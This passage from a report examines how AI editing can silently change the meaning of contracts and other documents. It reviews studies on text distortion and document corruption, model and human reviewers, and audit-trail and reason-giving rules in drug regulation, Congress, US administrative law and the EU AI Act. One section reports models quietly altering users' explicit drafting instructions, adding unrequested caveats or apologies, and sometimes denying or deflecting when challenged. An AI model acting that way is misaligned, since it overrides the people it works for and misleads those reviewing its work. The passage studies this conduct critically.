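- **The effect stays within the marked words.** The edits to "Fees" and to the Copyright Act both fail this test, because each changes the effect of a provision that the comparison leaves unmarked.
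- **The reader knows the field.** Someone who has never heard of consequential damages will not miss a waiver of them, and will not be alarmed when an edit deletes one.
- **The baseline is trusted.** If the earlier text already contains the mistake, the comparison presents the mistake as unchanged wording.
- **The reader can judge the edit without knowing its purpose.** The Maine judges could see exactly which words had changed between 1961 and 1965, and still could not tell what the legislature had wanted.

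The comparison is a sufficient explanation for many edits, including nearly all spelling corrections. If the model extends the time for payment from 30 days to 45, the comparison is sufficient when no other clause depends on that period, the lawyer knows what is normal in the trade, both sides agreed the previous draft, and the client has already said that anything up to 60 days is fine. But a comparison alone cannot show that no other clause depends on the edited text, so someone has to check the unmarked text. For a defined term, software can easily find every clause that uses it, but effects that do not depend on a shared word are harder to find.

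In the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund* (2013), pension funds advised by ASB supplied at least 99% of the money for a series of student housing ventures managed by a company called Scion. The two sides agreed by email that Scion would receive an extra share of the profits at two levels of return. ASB's lawyers left one of those levels out of their draft of the third contract, and Scion pointed out the omission. The next day a junior lawyer added the missing level but placed it above the paragraph that returned the investors' capital instead of below it. Scion would therefore start to collect its extra share before the investors had their money back.

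Nobody commented on the new draft. The junior lawyer later admitted that she lacked the experience to understand those provisions. The only thing wrong with the new paragraph was its position. A comparison would have marked the paragraph, and "added the missing profit share" would have been a true and faithful reason for it, but neither would have drawn attention to where it was placed.

Comparing a contract with an earlier one doesn't reveal errors that both contain, as the fourth contract shows. The junior lawyer copied the third contract, changing "First" to "8%" twice and "Second" to "12%" once. A comparison of the two would have shown those three replacements and left the misplaced paragraph unmarked. In 2010 Scion used its right to make ASB buy it out of that venture. The partners had put in about $47.8 million, but the property was worth $35.5 million. Scion nevertheless asked for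 $1.83 million, including about $1.5 million as its extra share of the profits. Without that share, its stake came to $347,792.

### Whether the editor's reasons matter

Courts in the United States and England generally read contracts objectively. They ask what the words would mean to a reasonable reader in the parties' position, and they disregard what one side privately had in mind. A sceptic could therefore object that an editor's reasons don't matter. On this view, once the word "paid" is in a signed contract, it makes no difference whether a model chose it for brevity, out of habit, or to save the supplier £800,000, because each side can see from a complete comparison what it is agreeing to.

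This is largely right as an account of interpretation. BHMI wanted the cap in its software lease because it feared lawsuits from its customer. It had not meant to give up its own fees, and it argued that losing them would be absurd. The Eighth Circuit enforced the plain wording anyway, holding that two sophisticated parties had agreed to a limit that could have favoured either of them. A margin comment reading "simplified wording" would be very unlikely to persuade a court to read "paid" as "payable". Purpose matters more in interpreting statutes, as the search through Maine's legislative history suggests, but even there the judges began with the text.

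The objection fails when the customer's lawyer is deciding whether to accept the edit, because there is no binding text to interpret yet. "Paid" has the same legal effect whatever the reason for it, but the sensible response depends on that reason. If the word is there because the supplier's insurer insists on a lower cap, the lawyer has to negotiate and may want a lower price in return. If it is there because the model tends to choose short words, the lawyer can reject the edit and nobody will mind.

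Knowing the reason for an edit also helps a lawyer find related edits. If the model was following an instruction to use shorter words, the lawyer knows to look for other places where a longer word had a legal effect. The comparison marks all these places, but it does not group them by cause or separate them from the harmless changes around them. Knowing the cause can also lead a lawyer to other affected documents. ASB found the misplaced paragraph while disputing the price of one venture. Because its lawyers had copied the same contract for later deals, ASB needed three contracts corrected.

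An editor's state of mind matters most when a court is deciding fault. In the Sixth Circuit's *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), a company dismissed one of its lawyers and offered him $38,000 to give up any legal claims against it. He retyped the company's document on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, and added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed it without noticing the change. Read objectively, the new words preserved those claims, and people are normally bound by what they sign even if they have not read it. But the lawyer admitted that he had made the change deliberately and meant to "turn the tables". The court found fraud and upheld an order restoring the company's original terms, a remedy called *reformation*. Comparing the two versions would have exposed the added words in seconds,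 but it could not have shown that he had disguised them on purpose.

The *Scion Breckenridge* judges also ordered reformation, although the person who made the edit was innocent, because one of Scion's founders had noticed the mistake, understood that his company would gain from it, and kept quiet. ASB's failure to read its own contracts carefully did not defeat its claim. Its best evidence was the emails recording what the two sides had agreed. They were more useful than a drafter's explanation of the edit would have been, because the court could correct the contract to match them.

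Suppose the two sides have agreed on "payable", and the supplier's lawyer sends a final version that contains "paid", with the change unmarked. If the model made the change and neither side noticed, both were mistaken about what they signed, and a court might restore the agreed word. Mutual mistake is the usual ground for reformation in Michigan, according to the Sixth Circuit. If the supplier's lawyer noticed the change and said nothing, the case looks like Scion's. If the lawyer told the model to lower the cap inconspicuously, it looks more like fraud. A comparison of the two versions would be the same in all three cases, so a court would need the lawyer's instructions to the model and the messages between the two sides to tell them apart.

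## How often AI editing changes meaning and whether reviewers notice

The edit from "payable" to "paid" is a hypothetical example, but language models do make edits like it. No single rate describes how often, because researchers have given models very different tasks and counted different things as a change of meaning.

The experiment closest to the lawyer's request to tidy a contract used student essays. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with what the student had done with the same advice.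 They tried five instructions:

- improve the essay generally;
- make only the edits that are necessary;
- fix the grammar without changing the content;
- finish an incomplete essay;
- expand on the existing ideas.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The clause had no grammatical error, but Claude Haiku, when instructed to correct grammar, changed it to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new clause makes the opposite claim and no longer supports the student's conclusion, which Claude Haiku kept but stated without "perhaps".

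A word-by-word comparison of that clause would accurately show "perks", "persistent" and "cons" deleted and "drawbacks" and "benefits" inserted. But "benefits" and "drawbacks" are more formal words for "perks" and "cons", so a hurried reader could mistake the edit for a change of tone and miss that the two ideas have swapped places.

This example shows that a grammar edit can reverse an argument, but not how often it happens. Abdulhai and colleagues say models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, and illustrate this with examples. Their strongest numbers are about wording. Even when told to make only necessary edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the students had in their drafts. When the students revised their own essays, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

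Some of the expert comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning, which complicates the results for the two narrowest instructions. A model that received such a comment and was told to fix only the grammar had two conflicting requests. But the comments can't fully explain the changes, because the models changed the essays even more without them. All three models were cheaper versions, and their makers have since released newer ones.

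### How the researchers measured a shift in meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues turned every draft into an embedding, the long list of numbers that stands for a text's content. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of such lists varies most, and plotted each essay along the top two. If a first draft has the list x₁ and its revision has x₂, the shift is Δ = x₂ − x₁. With w₁ and w₂ as the two directions, the plot shows the shift as an arrow:

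(w₁ · Δ, w₂ · Δ)

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were long and pointed roughly the same way, towards a region that contained no human essays. The pattern was the same with other embedding models.

A long arrow shows that the text changed a lot, but some of its length may come from a more formal tone, because embeddings respond to style as well as content. Style may also determine one of the plot's two axes, since a stylistic habit shared by every model revision can account for much of the variation in the set. A short arrow doesn't rule out a change in meaning, because the plot doesn't show changes at right angles to its axes, and reversing one clause barely alters the embedding of a whole essay.

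The researchers also compared word frequencies, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let p(w) and q(w) be the share of each draft's words that are the word w, and let m(w) be the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ p(w) log₂(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ q(w) log₂(q(w)/m(w))

The result is 0 when the drafts use the same words equally often and 1 when they share no words. Students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which shifted the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 under the general instruction, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

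Those figures are good evidence of heavy rewriting, but the measure behind them ignores word order. The divergence between "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" is zero because both sentences contain the same words. A researcher who relied on this measure would count a thorough but harmless rewording as a large change and miss a complete reversal of meaning like this one.

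### Twenty edits in succession

A contract may pass through a model many times before anyone signs it, and each round starts from the text the last one produced. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies how errors build up over such repeated edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

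To score an edit, researchers normally compare it with a correct answer, but writing thousands of these by hand is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each instruction with another that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's expense ledger into a separate file for each category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and compared the result with the starting document after each trip. The model began every edit in a fresh session, with some irrelevant documents alongside the one it had to change.

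The comparison used a separate program for each field. In the recipe program, ingredients and cooking steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips count for 20%. Changing 200g of butter to 800g lowers the score a lot, while changing 200g to 0.2kg doesn't affect it.

The researchers tested 19 models. These are the scores for the best three and for GPT-4o, an older model, with 100 meaning that the document came back intact:

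| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one sudden loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25 points on average, which is the source of the paper's widely repeated finding that leading models corrupt a quarter of a document. But most documents did not lose a quarter of their content. For these three models, more than 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by 10 points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in about 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, these failures lowered the score by about 50 points per run on average. Someone who checked a few of its documents could easily see only good ones.

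Scores were lower for longer documents. In a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 when the documents had about 10,000 tokens, or perhaps 15 pages. Many commercial contracts are longer than that. Scores were also lower when tasks varied. In another test, GPT 5.4 ended at 66.9 when it cycled through different tasks and at 87.1 when it repeated the same one.

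In the main test, the models wrote out the whole document again for every edit, so each edit could accidentally change any sentence. Four models were also tested with tools for reading files, writing them and running code, and they scored about 6 points worse on average than without the tools. They often rewrote files themselves when they could have run code, which can replace one word and leave the rest alone.

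These results apply to contracts only indirectly. Laban and colleagues found that models did best on Python code and repetitive, structured records, and worst on natural prose with a varied vocabulary. Contracts are repetitive but contain a lot of prose, so they may be among the harder documents, though this is an inference from results on other kinds of text. The method also requires instructions that another instruction can undo exactly. "Tidy this contract" has no exact opposite, so the test excludes the request that produced the edit to "Fees".

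Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to the attention the DELEGATE-52 paper received. It puts content loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% for Python. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, which measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or the user was satisfied. It adds that the researchers used basic tools, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and field-specific software.

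The clarification is fair as a description of the test, but figures for how much those checking steps help would make it more reassuring, especially as Microsoft sells its own contract-editing assistant. The models themselves have clearly improved. GPT-4o scored 14.7 in the test, while GPT 5.4, in a version sixteen months newer, scored 71.5. All three leading companies have since released newer models, which would probably lose less.

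### Drafts that depart from their instructions

A model can also change the meaning by writing something other than what the user asked for, and better models don't necessarily do this less. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clear business writing tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Models could suggest changes if they kept them separate from the draft. AlShikh counted the cases in which a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

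| Model | Silent changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 of 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 of 145 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models combined | 71 of 1,595 | 4.5% |

The gap between the two Claude models and the rest is far too large to be chance. Legal work was one of the four areas where it was widest. The Claude models silently changed 70.8% of legal drafts, and the other 13 models changed 19.9%, which is still about one in five. Those percentages match 17 of 24 drafts and 31 of 156, which suggests there were only about 12 legal tasks, so the true rates for legal work could be quite different.

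*When History Overrides Intent* (October 2026) reports something similar in workplace letters. Of 197 letters and announcements that models wrote, 71 (36%) contained unrequested changes. DeepSeek almost always produced the document, but it altered 28 of its 29 letters about rehiring someone and only 1 of its 15 announcements that a role was closing. Nearly all of its changes added an apology, self-blame or a conciliatory tone. GPT altered 9 of its 45 documents, and four of those changes were substantive.

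Changes like these tend to make the document softer or more cautious than the user wanted. That could matter legally, since an apology in an employment letter might later count as an admission.

Errors in newly drafted text are also harder to find than bad edits, because there is no earlier version to compare. Suppose the customer's lawyer tells the model to draft a new clause that caps liability at all amounts payable in the first year, and the model writes "paid" instead of "payable". A redline would mark the whole clause as new, so the lawyer has to check the draft against the instruction, which may exist only in a chat window.

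When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns of conversation, Claude acknowledged in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept the added caveats. Asking the model therefore takes little effort and often works, but the lawyer has to suspect a particular passage first. A separate problem is that a model's account of its own edits may not be faithful.

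### Models as reviewers

If people can't read every line, a second model might check the first one's work. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find flaws planted in a contract. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter more than 7,500 US commercial contracts from two existing collections, CUAD and ContractNLI. They made five kinds of alteration: ambiguity, omission, misaligned terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Each kind had one form that made the contract contradict itself and another that made it conflict with the law.

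In the first task, a model received the original contract and the altered one and had to say, yes or no, whether the document contained any discrepancies. The highest accuracy any model reached on any type of flaw was 55.8%, and most scores were well below that, even though this should be the easiest task because the model can compare the two texts.

Accuracy alone hides what went wrong. The misuse of defined terms is the flaw most like the edit to "Fees". For the form that made a CUAD contract contradict itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 91.4% of the altered contracts. But its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was only 48.6%. For every 100 altered contracts, it therefore gave 91 correct alarms and about 97 false ones. The accuracy figure implies that there were about 101 unaltered contracts for every 100 altered ones, so the model raised an alarm on roughly 95% of the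 contracts that had nothing wrong with them. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.2% | 46.9% | about 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.4% | 74.4% | about 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.7% | 91.4% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | 68.9% | about 88% |

None of the four could tell the two groups apart well enough to be useful, and GPT-4o mini did worse than chance.

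The task itself may explain some of these results. The prompt asked about discrepancies in "the document" when the model had two. Real contracts also contain their own mistakes, so a model that flagged an unaltered contract might have been right even though this counted as a false alarm. The models were also cheap or old even by the standards of 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally the most accurate, perhaps because it had written the flaws itself. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would do today, although the low scores for contradictions on LegDiff came from more capable models.

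In the other tasks, the models did not see the original contract. They had to classify an altered contract as contradicting itself, contradicting the law or doing neither, and their accuracy ranged from 47% to 73%. They also had to find each flaw, explain it and, if it contradicted a law, cite that law. The citations were right less than 14% of the time. Models given one worked example missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms.

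Ordinary comparison software can establish with certainty whether two contracts differ, so a sensible system would use it to find the differences and use a model only to judge them. Roy Choudhury and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which is much closer to how a lawyer works with a redline.

### People as reviewers

Researchers know much more about the changes that models make than about how often a lawyer would catch them. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the revised essays rather than asking the students to check them. Laban and colleagues used a program to score their documents. In the CLAUSE project, three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of the dataset and agreed that 98.58% of the alterations were real contradictions. But someone had already picked out the alterations for them, whereas a lawyer with a long redline has to find the important ones.

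In one trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those with access, 27 used it heavily and 28 generated little or none of their text with it. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result.

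Heavy users were also more likely to write essays that took no side. Their share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of people who wrote alone. For example, if 30% of essays written alone were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be. The model may not have caused all of this increase, because the researchers randomly assigned access to it but participants chose how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral, and it could have mislabelled some.

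Even so, the trial gives reason not to rely on a user's satisfaction. Participants could tell that the essay didn't sound like them, and they accepted it anyway. It is unclear from their ratings whether they noticed that it no longer took a side. They were also volunteers writing about happiness, with much less at stake than a lawyer responsible for a client's contract.

Whether reviewers notice an error probably also depends on the kind of error. Laban and colleagues suggest that people may notice deleted content more readily because the document gets shorter, while altered content takes careful reading to detect. They did not test this on readers. If they are right, improvements in the models have made reviewing harder in one respect. Deletions caused 70% to 73% of the damage from the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% from Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest of the damage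 was content that was still in the document but wrong.

A redline marks both kinds of error, provided the reviewer has the right earlier version, but the reviewer still has to recognise which marks matter. Suppose a redline has 60 marked changes, three of them affect someone's rights, and a careful lawyer has a 90% chance of spotting each of those three. The chance of spotting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of such contracts would go out with at least one harmful edit. The 90% is made up, and a real rate would depend on the lawyer, the deadline and how many harmless changes surround the harmful ones.

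There is little evidence on how well human reviewers catch changes to contracts. The lawsuits over Scion's contracts and Dayton-Hudson's retyped document show that professionals do miss them. But the law reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because cases like these reach court only when someone has missed a change, and the edits that lawyers catch don't lead to judgments.

It is also unclear whether a stated reason makes reviewers more accurate. A reason such as "changed to match clause 4" gives the lawyer something to check, but a label such as "grammar correction" beside the reversed clause about self-driving cars would have encouraged the student to skip it, much as the heading "Technical Amendments" may have reassured congressional staff. The explanations in the CLAUSE test suggest how easily a stated reason could mislead a reviewer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was itself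 one of the four models tested, graded them out of 5. Average scores ran from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness, so someone who judged the explanations by how well they read would have trusted them too much.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would plant harmful edits in a redline and give it to three groups of lawyers. One group would see no reasons for the edits, another would see accurate reasons, and the third would see plausible but wrong ones. If the third group caught fewer of the harmful edits than the group that saw no reasons, then giving reviewers explanations of unknown accuracy could be worse than giving them none.

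## Rules that require a record of changes, a reason for them, or both

Some legal rules treat a change and the reason for it as separate items. Lawmakers and regulators wrote most of them for laboratory technicians, factory staff, congressional committees and government agencies, long before language models could edit a document. Some require only a record of the change, others also require a reason, and a few require someone to check whether the reason is valid.

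### Drug and laboratory records

An *audit trail* is a computer-generated, time-stamped record of the creation, alteration and deletion of data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires one for many of the electronic records that drug companies keep. Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, as in force in June 2026, the trail must record the date and time of operators' entries and of any action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it. The rule does not require a reason for the change. It does not separately list the operator's name either, but companies must limit access to authorised people, so an inspector can normally find out who made a change.

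The FDA's laboratory-practice rule requires anyone who changes an entry to leave the original readable, give the reason, and date and sign the change. The same requirements apply to data in automated systems, where the record must identify the individual responsible. FindLaw's *§ 21.58.130 Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* reproduces the wording as of January 2025. According to eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, the rule covers nonclinical studies (those without human subjects) that support applications for permission to research or market a product. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule for its own studies, also in the eCFR, has the same wording on reasons.

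If a technician enters a rat's weight as 312 grams and later changes it to 213, the electronic-records rule requires the system to keep both figures and the time of the change. The laboratory-practice rule also requires the technician to write a reason, such as "digits transposed when copying from the scale", which a supervisor can check against the scale's printout. In this report's terms, the first rule requires output visibility, and the second adds process transparency, in the sense of a reason for one result.

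The reason for a change matters because an honest correction and a fraudulent one can leave the same audit trail. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) discusses chromatography, a technique that separates a sample into its components and plots each one as a peak. An analyst can make the peaks look smaller or larger by moving the baseline under them and reprocessing the data. Suppose the limit for an impurity is 0.20%, the first reading is 0.23%, and the reading after reprocessing is 0.18%. The audit trail would show both readings and the new settings, but not whether the analyst was correcting a faulty baseline or trying to make the batch pass.

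The FDA therefore recommends documenting a justification for the reprocessing. This guidance is not binding, but the agency is firmer about discarding a test result, which requires a valid, documented and scientifically sound justification. The staff who decide whether to release the batch must receive the original result and the investigation that discredited it, which lets them judge the reason against the evidence.

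### The European manufacturing rules

The EU's equivalent for medicine factories is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which interprets the legal principles of good manufacturing practice for computerised systems. Under Annex 11, companies should consider an audit trail on the basis of a risk assessment, so a low-risk system might not have one. Whatever the assessment finds, they should document the reason when someone changes or deletes relevant data. Under a separate clause, systems should be designed to record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Annex 11 sets no standard for a good reason, but companies should review their audit trails regularly.

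The proposed replacement is stricter. The Commission drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body through which national inspectorates coordinate their rules. In PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a clause headed "Who, what, when, why" would require the audit trail to capture the user, the old and new values, and the time. Whenever a user changed a value, the software would have to prompt them for a reason and store the answer. No user could edit the trail. People who had not taken part in the work would review it, and a key part of their review would be verifying the reason for each change they examined.

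Prompting for a reason does little to ensure a useful one, because a busy operator can just type "correction". The reviewer's duty to verify the reason makes that riskier for the operator. But the reviewer has nothing to look up unless the reason is specific, such as "digits transposed", which can be checked against the scale's printout.

The draft also seems to be written for changes made by a person. It calls for a log of "all manual user interactions", and the software has to prompt "the user" for the reason. If an AI model altered a value on its own, it is unclear whom the software would prompt. The person who accepts the model's change could be required to supply the reason, but the trail would then show why that person accepted the change, which may differ from what led the model to propose it.

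The 2011 text still applies. Consultation on the draft revision closed on 7 October 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* puts the number of comments at around 2,900. Under the official work plan, the revision was due to be finished in the last quarter of 2026, but on 25 November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described it as a work in progress.

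### What the draft annex on AI asks for

The Commission and PIC/S proposed a separate annex for AI at the same time. PIC/S's *Annex 22* would govern models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example is a model that uses photographs to identify and reject cracked vials. During testing, the system would have to record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using feature attribution or heat maps where these apply. Someone would then review the features before approving the test results, to check that the model relied on relevant ones. A model that rejected vials because of a shadow on the conveyor belt could score well in a test and still fail this review.

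The draft therefore asks companies to record evidence about the reasons for individual results during testing, and to use it for governance. Once the model is in use, the draft asks them to monitor its performance and inputs, and in some cases to keep records of human review, but not to record an attribution for every rejected vial. The system would also log the model's confidence in each test result, which can help the operator decide when to look more closely but does not give a reason for the result. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model mark the item "undecided".

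Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case that shows why the features matter. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a company whose AI tool read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved the proposals one by one, and each looked reasonable. A later review found that the tool had rated every report from one site as medium or low risk, although some of the problems should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool could not find words it knew, such as "sterile", it gave a lower rating.

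A complete audit trail of those approvals would have recorded the tool's proposal, the approver's name and the time, but no single entry would have shown a problem. A list of the words that drove each rating might have exposed the problem much sooner. But the feature review in the draft would have caught it only if the test data had included reports from the packaging site. The draft calls for test data that represents the full range of intended use.

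The draft would ban language models from critical uses because they can give different outputs for the same input. In other uses, a qualified person would be responsible for checking that their output was suitable. The final version may not keep the ban. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), and the agency held a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists questions for experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafters would have to decide whether to judge a model by its impact on the product instead of by its type.

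If the annex admits language models, its explainability section will need rethinking. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a language model's reasons are produced after the event and fit poorly with a requirement for feature attribution. In early November 2026 the annex was still a consultation draft, so manufacturers did not yet have to meet its requirements.

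### How the US House displays changes to law

The US House of Representatives has required a kind of redline since 28 January 1929. A bill often consists of instructions such as "strike 'payable' and insert 'paid'", which mean little without the law they amend. Under the *Ramseyer rule*, named after an Iowa congressman, a committee that reports a bill to amend a statute must show how the bill would change the existing text. The 2007–2008 version in *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States* calls this display a "comparative print". The current wording is slightly broader, covering the entire text of each section that the bill would amend. Omissions traditionally appear struck through and insertions in italics.

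If a member objects in time under the rule and the bill goes back to the committee, the committee must consider and report it again as though for the first time, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. But Speakers have also rejected objections where a report had complied in substance, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4, Chapters 15*. A later rule extended the requirement to bills headed for a vote of the whole House. Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* quotes the explanation that members should have an easily searchable electronic print by the end of 2017. The later rule also calls for a comparison between the text a committee reported and the text the House will vote on, because the wording can change between the two stages.

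According to Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*, the Ramseyer rule is meant to inform members of changes to existing law. A comparative print shows changes in wording well, but it leaves out any section the bill does not amend, such as section 203 of the Copyright Act in 1999. Showing more of the amended section helps a reader only if the effect of the change falls within that section.

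The print also contains no reason. Committee reports usually explain a bill's purpose, but the Ramseyer rule does not require them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* explains that when the House Rules Committee puts forward a revised version of a bill that another committee has reported, it uses particular language to tell members how large the changes are and how much they matter for policy. Typography cannot show how much a change matters, so someone has to judge it, and that judgement can be wrong, as the heading "Technical Amendments" was.

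### Agencies have to give their actual reasons

US courts demand more of federal agencies than the House demands of its committees. The Federal Communications Commission had long treated a single swear word on live television as too fleeting to punish, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be punished. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). It held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself in more detail if it is contradicting its own earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

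To meet this standard, an agency must acknowledge the change in policy, which may be much larger than the change in wording. Publishing an accurate redline of its rules is not enough, and the agency cannot change the substance while describing its policy as unchanged.

The reasons must also be the ones the agency relied on. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company. The Commission based its refusal on its understanding of judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers offered a different justification, drawn from its experience of reorganisations. The Court refused to consider it because the Commission had not relied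 on it when making the decision.

The Commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time giving its experience as the reason. The Court had rejected the first decision, but in 1947 it upheld the second because the stated grounds were different, even though the outcome for the managers was the same.

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security decided to end a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its reason was that the programme was unlawful. After a lower court asked for a fuller explanation, a new secretary issued a memo in 2018 that added several policy reasons. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court declined to consider the new reasons. The department could have made a fresh decision and defended it on any grounds, but it had chosen to explain the old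 decision, so only its original reasons counted. The Court found those inadequate, partly because the department had not considered how far people had come to rely on the programme.

A court will disregard an agency's reason for a decision, however sensible, lawful and well written, if the agency thought of it only after making the decision. This is close to a legal demand that an explanation be faithful and not merely plausible. The Court justified the rule partly on grounds of accountability, because people affected by a decision cannot respond to its reasons if those reasons keep changing.

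*Chenery* tests when an agency adopted its reason, which is easier to establish than whether the reason was sincere. An agency could write down a respectable but false reason on the day of the decision and pass. Judges ordinarily avoid questioning officials about their private thinking, but they made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. That is much closer to testing faithfulness, but the challengers needed emails and internal documents to prove it.

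Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in *Regents* also makes a respectable case that the rule is too strict. He argued that it should bar only justifications that lawyers invent during a lawsuit, and that the head of the department should be free to explain its decision more fully. He had a point, since the rule sometimes makes agencies repeat a procedure just to reach the same result. But a department head's later explanation can still be a rationalisation, and it is hard to see how a court could tell from the memo alone. The same difficulty arises when a lawyer asks a model in June why it edited a contract in May.

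These cases bind federal agencies, not private companies, and require an agency to give its grounds for a decision. If an agency used a model to draft a rule, a court would look for the agency's reasons and would not be particularly interested in the model's computation.

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach in Article 12. A *high-risk* AI system, the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, has to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to do three things:

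- identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitor the system after it goes on the market, which is the provider's job
- monitor its operation, which is the deployer's job.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify exactly what the logs must contain. But for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that identifies people in camera footage, the logs must include at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

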